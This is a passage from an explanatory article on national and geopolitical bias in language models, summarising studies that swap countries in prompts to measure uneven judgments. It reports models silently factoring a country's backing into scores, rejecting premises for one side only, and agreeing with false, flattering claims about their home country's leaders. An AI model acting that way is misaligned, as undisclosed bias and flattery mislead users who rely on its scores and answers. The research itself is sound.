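| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek Chat, when asked for reasons | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, scored the policies almost equally until Chupilkin asked it for a short justification. It then marked down those backed by China and Russia much more than the others. The exact figures are uncertain because Chupilkin ran each combination of policy and supporter only ten times.

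A country's support can be a legitimate consideration, since a government might use a shared system to spy on its partners. But the models factored it into the score without being asked, and a user who saw only the score wouldn't know they had.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on pairs of invented legal scenarios, such as a war crime, in which two countries swapped the roles of aggressor and victim. Another AI model scored how unevenly each model treated the two countries, on a scale from 0 to 15. All seven treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones, by 0.50 to 2.11 points.

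Some of the unevenness was ordinary inconsistency, because rewording a prompt's first sentence also changed the answers. Swapping the countries changed them by 1.24 points more than rewording did for pairs in conflict or tension, and by 0.57 points more for other pairs. Some models also rejected a scenario's premise when one country was the aggressor but accepted it when the other was. One version of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did this for 22.3 per cent of the pairs in conflict or tension.

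Users could allow for the bias more easily if every model favoured its maker's country. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found some evidence of this in seven small models. They compared each model before and after post-training, when developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Six of the seven moved in the direction associated with their maker's country or region. An older Qwen model went from nearly neutral to favouring China at odds of about 18 to 1. But with only seven models, a split at least this lopsided would happen by chance about one time in eight.

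*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) found no such pattern in 24 newer models, half American and half Chinese. It tested requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others, and swapped the nationalities of the user and the person affected. Models from both countries were more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others. They slightly favoured Americans when nobody would lose power. These effects were small, with average refusal rates differing by at most 1.7 percentage points between the American and Chinese sides. Refusing to help someone is also different from judging who is right, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

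Asking one American model and one Chinese model wouldn't provide two independent opinions either. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys of values to ten models from each country, and all twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

National favouritism may also affect a model's factual answers. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) cites research in which models that favoured their home country became more likely to agree with false, flattering claims about its leaders.

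*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found that simple instructions to be fair had only a limited effect on how models judged disputed historical events. Users can instead swap the countries' names and see whether the verdict changes, or remove the names. Hiding the names had little effect on the AI judge that Abboud and colleagues used, but that judge compared pairs of answers for consistency, which is easier than deciding which country treats foreigners better.

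For that decision, the facts would often identify the United States or China, so a model that couldn't tell which country was which would be missing information about their records. A model could still help by listing what each country has done to and for foreigners, with sources that people from both countries and elsewhere could check. Those people would then have to decide how much each act should count.
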